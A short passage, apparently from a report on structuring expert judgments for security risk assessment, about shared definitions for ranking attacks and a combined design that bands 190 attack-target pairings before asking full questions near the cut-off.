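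Rankings and bands also need the same definitions of attacker, target and success as the full questions. If one expert ranks attacks by how often they yield a password and another by how often they yield the whole file, their lists will differ even if they hold the same beliefs. The definitions take effort to write, but the questioner writes them only once and experts can use them for every judgment, so dropping them would save the experts little time.

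A study can also combine the designs. Experts could first sort all 190 pairings into bands, which takes an hour and a half at 30 seconds each. The organisers could then ask full questions about the pairings where the experts' bands fall on both sides of the cut-off, because a clearer question or better evidence is most likely to change what a developer has to do in those cases.
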